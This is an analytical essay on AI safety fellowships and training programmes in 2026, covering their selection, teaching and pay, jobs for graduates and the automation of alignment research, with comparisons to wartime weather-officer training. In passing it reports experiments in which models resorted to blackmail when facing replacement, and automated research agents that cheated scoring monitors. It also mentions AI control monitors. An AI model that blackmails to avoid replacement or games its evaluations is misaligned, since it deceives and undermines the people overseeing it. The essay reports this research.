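AI safety researchers study whether AI systems will do what people want, and how to limit the harm if they don't. Many run experiments on existing models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an experiment in which junior researchers on its fellowship put 16 models in simulated offices, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. Models from several companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or conflicting goals. Other researchers study a model's internal workings (interpretability), write tests of what models can do (evaluations), or design safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its users (AI control). Some work on mathematical theory or government policy.

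### The programmes in 2026

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a nonprofit that pairs fellows with working researchers, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for a 12-week programme, the largest it had planned. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, and the autumn cohort began a 10-week programme on 28 September.

Anthropic's fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people over six months. It now lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine-learning systems, so some fellows may not be doing safety research. OpenAI started its own safety fellowship on 14 September 2026, with desks at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Constellation runs the Astra Fellowship,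 and its *Astra Fellowship* names 11 mentors for the experimental research stream and 34 for the strategy and governance stream.

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) and Pivotal share a building in London. ARENA teaches machine-learning skills in four to five weeks, and its ninth course began on 5 October. Pivotal runs a nine-week research fellowship.

| Programme | Length | People | Share accepted | Pay | Mentors or teachers |
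|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | 120 planned | about 5% | $15,000, plus housing and meals | 100 planned |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months | over 200 since early 2025 | — | $3,850 a week | — |
| Astra (Constellation), 2026 | 5 months | — | — | $8,400 a month | 45 named |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026-27 | nearly 5 months | — | — | monthly stipend | — |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks | about 25 | — | — | — |
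| ARENA, May-June 2026 | 4 to 5 weeks | 26 finished | about 6% | housing and food | 4 teaching assistants |

Anthropic's pay comes to nearly $17,000 a month, about twice Astra's. MATS pays $5,000 a month this autumn, but also covers housing and meals.

The cheaper programmes take more people. SPAR offers mentor-led projects, and a commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* counted more than 80 in one round in 2025. BlueDot Impact teaches online and, according to Longterm Wiki, has trained more than 7,000 people without paying them. The wiki's figures for MATS are well out of date, so this number may be too.

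### Who gets in

In the winter of 1942-43 the UMC accepted about a third of its applicants, whereas MATS accepts 4 to 7 per cent. The UMC had to fill thousands of places by a deadline, while MATS has far more applicants than it can pay for and supervise.

The AI safety programmes and the wartime courses both recruited people trained in other subjects. Anthropic's fellows have come from fields including physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, and do not need a doctorate or previous work in machine learning. ARENA's summer cohort was more academic, with twelve of the 26 holding or working towards a doctorate. Some came from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, but eight already had work or research experience in AI safety. Hardly any of the wartime cadets are likely to have worked in meteorology before.

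The UMC's readers judged applicants mostly by their college transcripts, but MATS asks to see them work. For its next cohort, which starts in January 2027, MATS describes these steps:

1. Applicants send their background and some written answers, and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning.
2. Those applying to do experimental research take one or two further tests, of their judgment about research and their technical skill. The coding test takes three to five hours.
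3. The remaining applicants choose mentors and rank them.
4. Mentors rank the applicants, often after interviews and more test work, and MATS matches the two sets of rankings.

The reasoning test resembles the arithmetic and block-counting in the Army's classification test. The later steps have no wartime equivalent. In 1942, for example, the weather courses did not ask chemistry graduates to draw a weather map before admitting them.

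AI safety programmes also have to judge applicants' motives. The skills ARENA teaches are just as useful for making AI more powerful, so ARENA looks first for people likely to go into safety, and advertises mainly where such people will see it. The AAF could order its graduates to weather stations, though it also ordered some elsewhere.

### How well the selection works

MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application records on a separate website, gives more detail. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and MATS made about 120 offers. A language model screened the applications and scored those that passed. For experimental research, MATS combined the scores like this:

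$$\text{score} = 0.50\,R + 0.35\,(0.5M + 0.3S + 0.2Q) + 0.15\,P$$

Here *R* is research skill, *M* machine-learning engineering, *S* software engineering, *Q* mathematics and *P* soft skills. MATS multiplied *R* by 0.85 if the applicant's research was close to the mentors' subjects but not within them, and by 0.60 if it was distant. An excellent physicist with no related research could therefore lose a fifth of the maximum score. Mathematics counted for 7 per cent. The AAF chose its cadets largely for their mathematics and physics, and nearly all of them would have scored as "distant".

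The analysis also compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. In three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but had almost no relation to the ratings of those admitted. The test may still have been useful, because mentors rated only the people who got in, and nobody knows how the worst scorers would have done.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tried to predict mentors' ratings of fellows from everything in their applications. The applications accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. The text gives the share as less than 25 per cent, but two of these three figures are higher. The true shares are probably lower than the figures, because each calculation used fewer than 70 people, and a formula fitted to so few will pick up some chance patterns. The ratings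 are also imperfect. Mentors scored four qualities separately, but the scores rose and fell together, which suggests that each mentor had one general impression of each fellow.

A very selective programme cannot predict well which of the people it admits will do best. The wartime selectors had an easier job because they only needed people who could pass a known course, and roughly nine in ten cadets passed.

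### A syllabus or an apprenticeship

ARENA is the programme most like the A course. Everyone follows the same syllabus:

| Week | Subject | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (optional) | Neural networks | learn how to build and train a simple network |
| 2 | Transformers and interpretability | build a small version of the kind of network used in chatbots, and repeat the results of important papers |
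| 3 | Reinforcement learning | train programs by rewarding them, including the method that uses human feedback to train chatbots |
| 4 | Evaluations | design tests of dangerous abilities and build AI agents |
| 5 | Project | do a short project of their own and get careers advice |

A morning lecture introduces the day's topic, and participants then work through exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. Cadets likewise spent most of their class time working on charts in the laboratory. Participants also complained about the pace, as cadets had. About ten of the 26 criticised the lectures, mostly for being rushed, and some participants got through only about half of the interpretability material. With all four teaching assistants present, each would have had six or seven participants, slightly better than New York University's eight cadets per instructor in 1944. But the assistants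 rotated, so the usual ratio was probably worse.

The fellowships have no common syllabus. A MATS fellow spends 40 hours a week on a research project, writes a research plan halfway through and presents the results at the end. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, which comes to about 12 hours over the summer programme. An A course cadet had about 12 hours of lectures every week, though he might share the lecturer with 160 others. Most MATS fellows also meet weekly with a research manager on MATS's staff, who, according to MATS, helps with stalled projects, research plans and career advice.

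How much fellows learn from a mentor depends on the mentor. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists a biosecurity mentor who offers two half-hour meetings a week and no help with code. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that works on theory, spend one to three hours a week with their mentor and about a quarter of their time working with or learning from other researchers. Some mentors assign the project, while Anthropic's mentors present project ideas in the first week and fellows try some before choosing.

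The two kinds of teaching fit different jobs. A weather officer had to carry out a known procedure reliably every six hours, which a class can practise together. A researcher has to work out which question to ask and whether the answer is right, and people usually learn this by working beside somebody who already does it. A fellow is more like one of Rossby's handful of graduate students at MIT around 1930 than like a cadet in 1943.

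### From one programme to the next

The AAF created the B and C courses to feed the A course. AI safety has a similar sequence of programmes, though nobody planned it as a whole. MATS advises unsuccessful or hesitant applicants to try SPAR, ARENA or a short course called ML4Good. ARENA reports that its graduates have gone on to MATS, Pivotal and LASR Labs, another research programme. Some of ARENA's participants in 2026 had moved the other way, having just finished a fellowship elsewhere.

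A student who did ARENA and then the MATS summer programme would spend about 17 weeks in training. MATS also offers funded extensions of six to twelve months, and recently accepted about 80 per cent of the fellows who applied for one. With an extension, the whole path would take 10 to 16 months, plus the gaps between programmes. A student on the wartime B course needed about 15 months to become a weather officer, and one on the C course needed 20.

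AI safety students take less risk in one way, because ARENA's graduates can use what they learned even if MATS rejects them, whereas the C course taught no meteorology and was of little use to the weather service once the A course closed. But each AI safety programme selects its own students, and finishing one doesn't guarantee a place in the next. The AAF, by contrast, felt it had promised its B students a commission.

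### Whether mentors are scarce

In 1943 the schools ran short of instructors because the AAF had multiplied its classes. MATS, by contrast, has had more would-be mentors than it needed. For its winter 2024-25 cohort, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to accept 80 fellows.

MATS asked 12 outside advisers to rate the applicants and took those who scored at least seven out of ten. It also took some who scored between five and seven, partly to keep a variety of research. It kept the advisers' names private at first, then published some of them after a reader objected that outsiders could not judge the process without them.

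Mentors at MATS have since become more plentiful relative to fellows. In the winter of 2023-24 MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, or about three fellows per mentor. For summer 2026 it plans to have 1.2 fellows per mentor. These ratios overstate the improvement, because several mentors may share one project, but MATS seems able to find mentors.

Experienced mentors with time to supervise are harder to find. When MATS surveyed its former fellows, 72 per cent called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. The mentors who helped least generally had very little time or had supervised few people before. Late in 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organisations are short of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. MATS has some interest in that conclusion, since it promotes better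 training as a way to relieve the shortage, but the conclusion fits what its former fellows said.

An hour a week for each of 120 fellows takes 120 hours, the working week of three people. The field can clearly supply that minimum, but it is much less clear that it could give several times as many people the three hours a week that some fellows get.

The wartime schools solved their shortage by keeping some of the best cadets to teach the next class. AI safety programmes have done something similar, but usually after the graduates have worked as researchers:

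- Aryan Bhatt was an Astra fellow under Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He now runs a team at Redwood and is an Astra mentor himself.
- Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra. They went on to co-found the AI Futures Project, and both now mentor for Astra.
- Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, is both a former MATS fellow and a MATS mentor.

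Having former fellows mentor only after they have built a research record should avoid the complaint that Chanute's instructors knew the course but had never worked at a station. It is also slower, because building that record takes time, whereas a cadet who graduated in September 1943 could be teaching in October. None of the programmes has compared former fellows with other mentors, so it is not known whether they teach better.

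### Less agreement about what to teach

The biggest difference is that the wartime courses taught a more settled subject. By the time the largest classes began in 1943, American universities had been teaching the Bergen methods for about 15 years. Forecasters could also check their work against the weather quickly, within hours or days in the 1944 test.

AI safety researchers can check some things just as quickly, such as whether a monitor catches bad behaviour that they planted in a model. It is much harder to know whether the monitor would catch a more capable model that was trying to hide its bad behaviour. MATS has conceded that defining good research in its field is "very complicated".

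The subjects these programmes cover have changed within a few years. In MATS's winter 2023-24 cohort, 52 per cent of the fellows' presentations included interpretability research. A year later MATS accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor, and relatively many of those who worked on evaluations, oversight and control. ARENA's second course had a section on training models at scale, but by 2026 ARENA had dropped this from its weekly subjects and added a week on evaluations. ARENA warns that techniques can become obsolete within months. One participant asked whether the course should spend less time on interpretability, and others wanted to know what makes an evaluation good.

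The skills that AI safety researchers need also vary by research area, whereas in 1943 the AAF could write one list of requirements for every weather officer. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that interpretability mentors favoured applicants with strong mathematics and research skills, while control mentors favoured software engineering and soft skills.

Having a hundred mentors with different ideas is a reasonable way to teach a field in this state. If some of their methods turn out to be wrong, the other mentors' fellows will have learned different ones. A standard 33-week syllabus would teach thousands of people whichever methods its writers preferred. Meteorology also had rival methods, and the wartime courses made the Bergen school's dominant in America. That worked out well because the Bergen school was mostly right, but nobody can yet be as confident about any one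 approach to AI safety.

The drawback is that graduates of different mentors have little training in common, so nobody can set them the same examination. The UMC used uniform papers to compare colleges, but MATS can't easily compare its mentors this way.

### What the trainees learn

ARENA has published the most direct evidence of learning. Its staff asked the 26 participants to rate their own skills from 1 to 10, before the first day and again on the last.

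| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Building a small transformer | 6.6 | 9.2 |

Participants also guessed that learning the material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks. They guessed 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning but only 1.3 for evaluations, slightly more than the week ARENA spent on that topic.

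The gains are large, but they are self-ratings from people who had just enjoyed a free course in London, and ARENA had no comparison group. ARENA's own staff wrote the report, and the course depends on a funder, Coefficient Giving, that presumably wants to know whether it works. ARENA did ask participants afterwards whether their first ratings had been accurate. Most thought so, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, which would make the gains look bigger than they were. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, and a similar test on the last day would be an easy way to measure some of the improvement directly.

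In the winter of 2023-24 MATS had former fellows grade the new fellows' research plans, and the median mark was 76 out of 100. There was no mark from the start of the programme to compare this with, so it shows how good the plans were but not how much the fellows had improved. Mentors' ratings have the same problem, and mentors are also rating people they chose.

Published work is harder to inflate. Anthropic says that over 65 per cent of its fellows have published work from the fellowship. It said on an earlier recruitment page that over 80 per cent of previous cohorts had produced papers, though the lower figure may include people who haven't finished yet. But fellows get an experienced mentor, a ready-made project and about $15,000 a month for computing, and many would publish more under those conditions whether or not they had become better researchers.

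Some of the benefit may come from credentials and connections rather than learning. In an optional 2025 survey of former MATS fellows, 32 said the programme had helped them by improving their research or technical skills, 30 by strengthening their CVs and 24 through professional connections. These figures suggest that a stronger CV mattered about as much to them as better skills. The analysis that reports the figures states that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but its own table shows that they named skills most often.

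The fellows were also able people with other options. In the summer of 2023, half of the MATS fellows said they might otherwise have done independent research, and 46 per cent said they might have studied on their own. Measuring what MATS adds would require following similar people who did not attend. The summer 2026 selection left about 63 applicants on a waiting list. Comparing those who never got a place with the lowest-ranked fellows would be a fairly good test.

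## Whether there will be work for the people AI safety programmes train

MATS would train 360 people a year if each of its three yearly cohorts had the 120 places planned for summer 2026. The whole AI safety field had about 600 technical researchers in 2025, by the most detailed published count.

### How many people work on AI safety

The count comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in the field use. The author searched for AI safety organisations using Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had.

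| Kind of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

The technical list contains a small mistake, since Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people and with 40. The policy figure is probably too high. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and a commenter from the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI. An academic who also commented thought the total was too low because many university researchers work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. The author agreed that the post really counts people at AI safety organisations.

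Publications suggest that the academic was right. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified the papers accepted at machine-learning and AI ethics venues and found 160 on AI safety in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. That is an eightfold rise in two years, while the technical workforce was growing by about 21 per cent a year. Most of the new papers probably came from people outside the listed organisations, though some researchers may have started to describe their existing work as safety.

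The post also seems to miss people at the large AI companies, giving a total of 105 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted about 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of their employees, without defining a safety role. Using Olson's figure instead of the post's would raise the estimate for the whole field to nearly 1,400 people.

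For people now in training, the number of new jobs matters more than the total. The post's figures imply about 230 more jobs a year between 2022 and 2025, about 100 of them technical, and part of that increase may come from a more thorough search. MATS alone could therefore soon train more people each year than the listed organisations have been adding. That would not necessarily produce a surplus, because some of those people will replace others who leave, and some will work at universities or companies that the post undercounts. But if several programmes grew quickly at once, there would probably be too few jobs for the people they train.

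The expansion in AI safety is still much smaller, relative to the size of the field, than the wartime one in weather forecasting. The AAF trained about 16 weather officers for every forecaster the country had in 1940. MATS has trained 446 fellows in about four years, roughly one for each person working in AI safety in 2022.

### Where the alumni went

MATS says that about 80 per cent of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and that about 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety start-ups. By contrast, the Academy committee of 1958 estimated that about 80 per cent of the wartime weather trainees left meteorology.

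The comparison somewhat favours MATS, because MATS accepts people who already want to work in the field, while many weather cadets wanted a useful way to spend the war. MATS's fellows also finished recently, and many more may leave the field over the next decade. Even so, 80 per cent of 446 is about 360 people, at least a quarter of the field on either count. Either MATS has become one of the field's main sources of staff, or both counts are far too low.

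The evidence for individual cohorts is weaker. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 former fellows answered an optional survey, and more than four in five respondents from every cohort reported working at an AI safety organisation. Engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, according to the unsigned analysis of MATS's records. The written summary also gives a lower range than the table, "50–80%+".

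The 80 per cent figure does not separate nonprofits, government institutes and universities from the companies that build the most capable models. An older MATS survey, of people who finished before the winter of 2023-24, found three working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The third was helping start-ups at an incubator, and described the start-ups as boosting safety.

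### What employers say they lack

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The leaders of 38 organisations had the most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI safety. MATS and ARENA mostly train junior technical researchers, who are not on this list.

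For technical work, employers want experience. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that the organisations most wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. BlueDot doesn't make money by supplying senior researchers, so it had little reason to invent this finding. The managers MATS interviewed wanted the same, and gave more weight to a reference from a colleague who had worked with the candidate than to a degree, an interview or even a publication.

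Job advertisements show the same preference. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected every open post at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Of the 69 posts, about four (6 per cent) were open to people early in their careers, and 46 per cent had a senior title. That month MATS was starting a cohort with 120 planned places. The snapshot leaves out the large AI companies and jobs that went to people a manager already knew, and many fellows probably find work through such contacts. It covers only eight organisations on one day, so the exact percentages mean little, but a beginner who relied on advertisements would have found very few jobs to apply for.

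Employers do not lack applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Reading them would take under six hours at 30 seconds each, the shortest time an interviewee reported, and about 56 hours at five minutes each. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 applicants in a round who immediately looked qualified, yet posts stayed empty for months.

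### Whether to train many more people

Some people think the field should expand much faster. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) calls access to technical talent the bottleneck for AI safety, and the few hundred people MATS has trained a small number for the size of the problem. It proposes recruiting from consulting firms, some of which employ hundreds of thousands of people. Its estimate of how many could do the work is based on a search of LinkedIn profiles for people with machine-learning research skills, some of whom were tested in a work trial lasting several days.

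Selecting people through work trials is much like the AAF's search for men with calculus and physics, but it is better in one way, because the AAF relied on transcripts. Work trials matter because CVs can mislead. One organisation in the 25 interviews found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in its trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well.

However, finding more capable engineers would not help an employer that already has 670 applicants and cannot fill the post. A better argument for expansion is that the field may suddenly need many more researchers, and not having trained them could do far more harm than training too many. The same reasoning justified some of the AAF's surplus in 1942. It works only if the extra people are still available and still know something useful when they are needed. In 1946 the Army could not persuade enough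 of its former weather officers to return, though they had been out of the work for only a year or so. AI safety researchers' training may also be obsolete by the time they are needed, as ARENA warns.

According to MATS, a shortage of supervisors limits hiring even at organisations with the money to hire, because each senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the quality of the work falls. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but could not get approval for more posts. On this view, training more juniors mostly adds to the number of people waiting for jobs.

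That is probably correct for the next year or two, but it cannot be a permanent reason to hire only experienced people, because senior researchers start as juniors. Many people in the field are willing to mentor for a short time, and MATS's would-be mentors asked for far more fellows than it could accept. But supervising an employee takes much more than an hour a week for 12 weeks, so the field can have many willing mentors and still lack people to supervise junior staff. This suggests that longer funded placements, such as MATS's extensions, may relieve the shortage better than more first-time places.

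Cautious hiring makes the shortage worse. Seven of the professionals trying to enter the field described it, including employers who openly preferred an empty post to the risk of choosing the wrong person. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A technology professional said large companies hire faster by making an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement. A small organisation has more reason to be careful, since one bad hire can take up much of its managers' time. Most of the 25 interviewees were also trying to get jobs, and applicants see the harm done by a slow process more clearly than the harm done by a bad hire. But if an organisation expects very powerful AI within a few years, leaving a post empty for eight months uses up a large part of the time it has.

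By these accounts, AI safety employers treat a bad hire as worse than an empty post, and applicants bear most of the burden. At least three of those interviewed had left stable, well-paid jobs to try to enter the field. The AAF, by contrast, accepted thousands of cadets and found other duties for the surplus.

A third argument is that if the programmes mainly supply the companies building the most capable models, they may speed up the development they are supposed to make safer. This worry is reasonable, since fellows learn to train and test models, and a company can move its staff to other teams. Safety work can also make a product more attractive, because customers want models that resist manipulation and flag uncertain answers.

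The published figures neither confirm the worry nor rule it out. The two former fellows on pretraining at Anthropic are too few to show a pattern, and the 80 per cent figure counts joining a company's safety team as a success. MATS gives a good reason to want people there, which is that nobody can learn outside the large companies how to build a safety technique into a working product without making the product worse in other ways. The companies fill most of these posts from their own engineers, so fellows are more likely to get research posts.

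The companies' hiring has also grown most visibly in sales, not safety. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's openings and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. A programme that relied on the companies to employ its graduates would depend on safety budgets that compete with sales.

### Researchers that are not people

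The preparatory courses of 1943 kept training students for a job the AAF had decided it did not need to fill. In AI safety, the forecast most likely to change is how much of the research will be done by people rather than AI.

The organisations MATS interviewed mostly wanted what it calls Iterators, researchers who quickly run experiments on an established line of work. They expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take it over. A student who started ARENA in October 2026 and went on to MATS and one of its extensions would finish between about August 2027 and early 2028, or later if there were gaps between programmes. The two-to-five-year period starts at the end of 2027, so some students now starting may finish just as employers begin to want fewer people like them.

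*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published that August, tested how well AI systems can already do this kind of work. The researchers had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, flattery of the user, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Chen did the study as an Anthropic fellow, so one of the programmes trained a person who then studied how to automate safety research.

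For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, and submitted its code to a monitor that checked for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read each other's results on a shared forum.

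Three to five public benchmarks measured each behaviour. On every benchmark the study calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score of 1 the new method had covered:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

It combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the root. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on each of three benchmarks would score 60 per cent, while one that closed 90 per cent on two and nothing on the third would score zero. An agent therefore could not win by doing well on only some of the benchmarks. Methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions did not count.

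The agents' leading method also improved the model on all ten behaviours when tested on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods generally still worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass it. Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

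The study does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test an idea and improve it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Anthropic's summary says that on deception the agents' best method closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, against an average of 20 per cent for six human proposals. But it also says that Claude's best was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

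An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding processors, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. A company that needs many attempts at a measurable problem therefore has an obvious reason to use agents.

The study covers only problems that people had already learned to measure. Chen and colleagues say that the result may not extend to open-ended research, that researchers at the leading companies might have done better than the 28, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The version on Anthropic's alignment blog has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the narrower one describes the evidence better. The monitors also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). Most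 of these were resubmissions of an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score.

A few months earlier, the agents had done well at a less settled problem, an alignment task in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap, far more than human researchers did, but also found ways to cheat the scoring. This task, too, had a score the agents could improve by trial and error.

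### Work that is hard to check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute give the main reason to expect that people will still be needed. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that much of the important work in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has no clear test of success, and that human judgment about it is often wrong in consistent ways. Nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what these show about the real system.

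Somebody also has to combine the evidence. Suppose five tests indicate that a model is safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five mislead is one in 100,000. If all five mislead only when one shared assumption is wrong, the chance is still one in ten. Agents that share the same training are likely to make the same mistakes, so more research from them may add less assurance than it seems to. Training agents on human approval also tends to leave the errors that reviewers are worst at catching.

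Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has these problems too, but they argue that automation makes them worse, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. This does not mean the field will need more people. In their sketch of a later stage of automation, people would act like a funding body, evaluating the agents' work and deciding where resources go. That would take good judgment, but a few people might oversee a great deal of research.

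AI systems could do a very large amount of research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write). In one benchmark, a model used about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's models could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as experts would cost no more to run than today's, and that all of the company's computing capacity goes to research, leaving none for customers. But even one-thousandth of the lowest figure, 2 million, would be 2,000, more than three times the 600 technical researchers of 2025.

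The weather service went through a small version of this in 1945 with master forecasting, which left the forecaster at each station to judge whether the central charts fitted the local weather. The managers MATS interviewed describe something similar in programming, where experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by AI systems, while juniors often accept it. This makes experienced people more valuable and beginners harder to employ, which is a problem for programmes that train beginners. The programmes would do better to teach fellows how to check results and choose problems than how to run experiments faster.

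### The boom and slump in physics

In American physics, the shortage of scientists lasted long after the war. The government supported physics generously after 1945, mostly for defence, and spent more after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. American universities awarded about 500 physics doctorates a year in the late 1950s and about 1,500 a year around 1970. Then federal support fell, jobs became scarce, and the number of new doctorates dropped by more than a third during the 1970s.

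A doctorate took five years or more, so students who had started when employers were competing for physicists finished when few were hiring. The C course had the same weakness, over months rather than years. The physics slump came when the government, which paid for both the training and many of the jobs, changed its priorities, without a peace treaty or an order to close the courses.

The physicists had an advantage over the B and C students of 1943 because their doctorates were useful in industry and computing. AI safety fellows have the same advantage, and it is stronger while AI companies are hiring. But they may use their skills in jobs outside safety, just as most weather officers went back to chemistry or engineering.

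### Many employers and no promises

AI safety programmes can adjust faster than the AAF could. MATS chooses a new cohort every four months, and its 12-week programme commits it to little once it ends, though the longer extensions commit it for up to a year. Unlike the AAF, MATS has promised its trainees nothing about what happens after the programme.

Because the programmes don't promise jobs, misjudging demand does them less harm and their students more. The AAF could send a surplus weather officer to train as a navigator on full pay, while a fellow who finds no post has to look for another career alone. Conscription also kept wartime cadets in the service whatever they thought of their prospects, but a fellow can leave at any time. In principle, a surplus should therefore correct itself as people see that jobs are scarce and stop applying, but this had not happened by the summer of 2026,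 when about 2,200 people applied to MATS.

The planners of 1943 knew that the war would end, but nobody knows when the need for AI safety research will end, and it might grow as AI systems become more powerful. A new law or a serious accident could make employers want hundreds of people at short notice, just as the Army's weather service was short of officers within two years of closing its main courses. That is a reason to keep the programmes running at a moderate size even if jobs become scarce for a time.

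*New talent is coming to AI safety* asks how other high-risk industries limit the harm from hiring the wrong person. The weather courses offer a partial answer. The AAF started with a known job, trained people for it in groups, tested them every week, and reassigned those who did not fit. An AI safety organisation with ten people cannot do this alone, but several could do it together by sharing work trials. MATS found employers who wanted four-week trials, which could assess four or five times as many candidates as present fellowships do.

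Having many employers also protects the field less than it appears to. MATS could not run its next programmes without money from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. ARENA also depends on Coefficient Giving. Such donors also support many of the nonprofits that hire the graduates. If one of the largest donors revised its view of the field as abruptly as Giles revised the AAF's estimate in May 1943, training places and jobs could shrink together.
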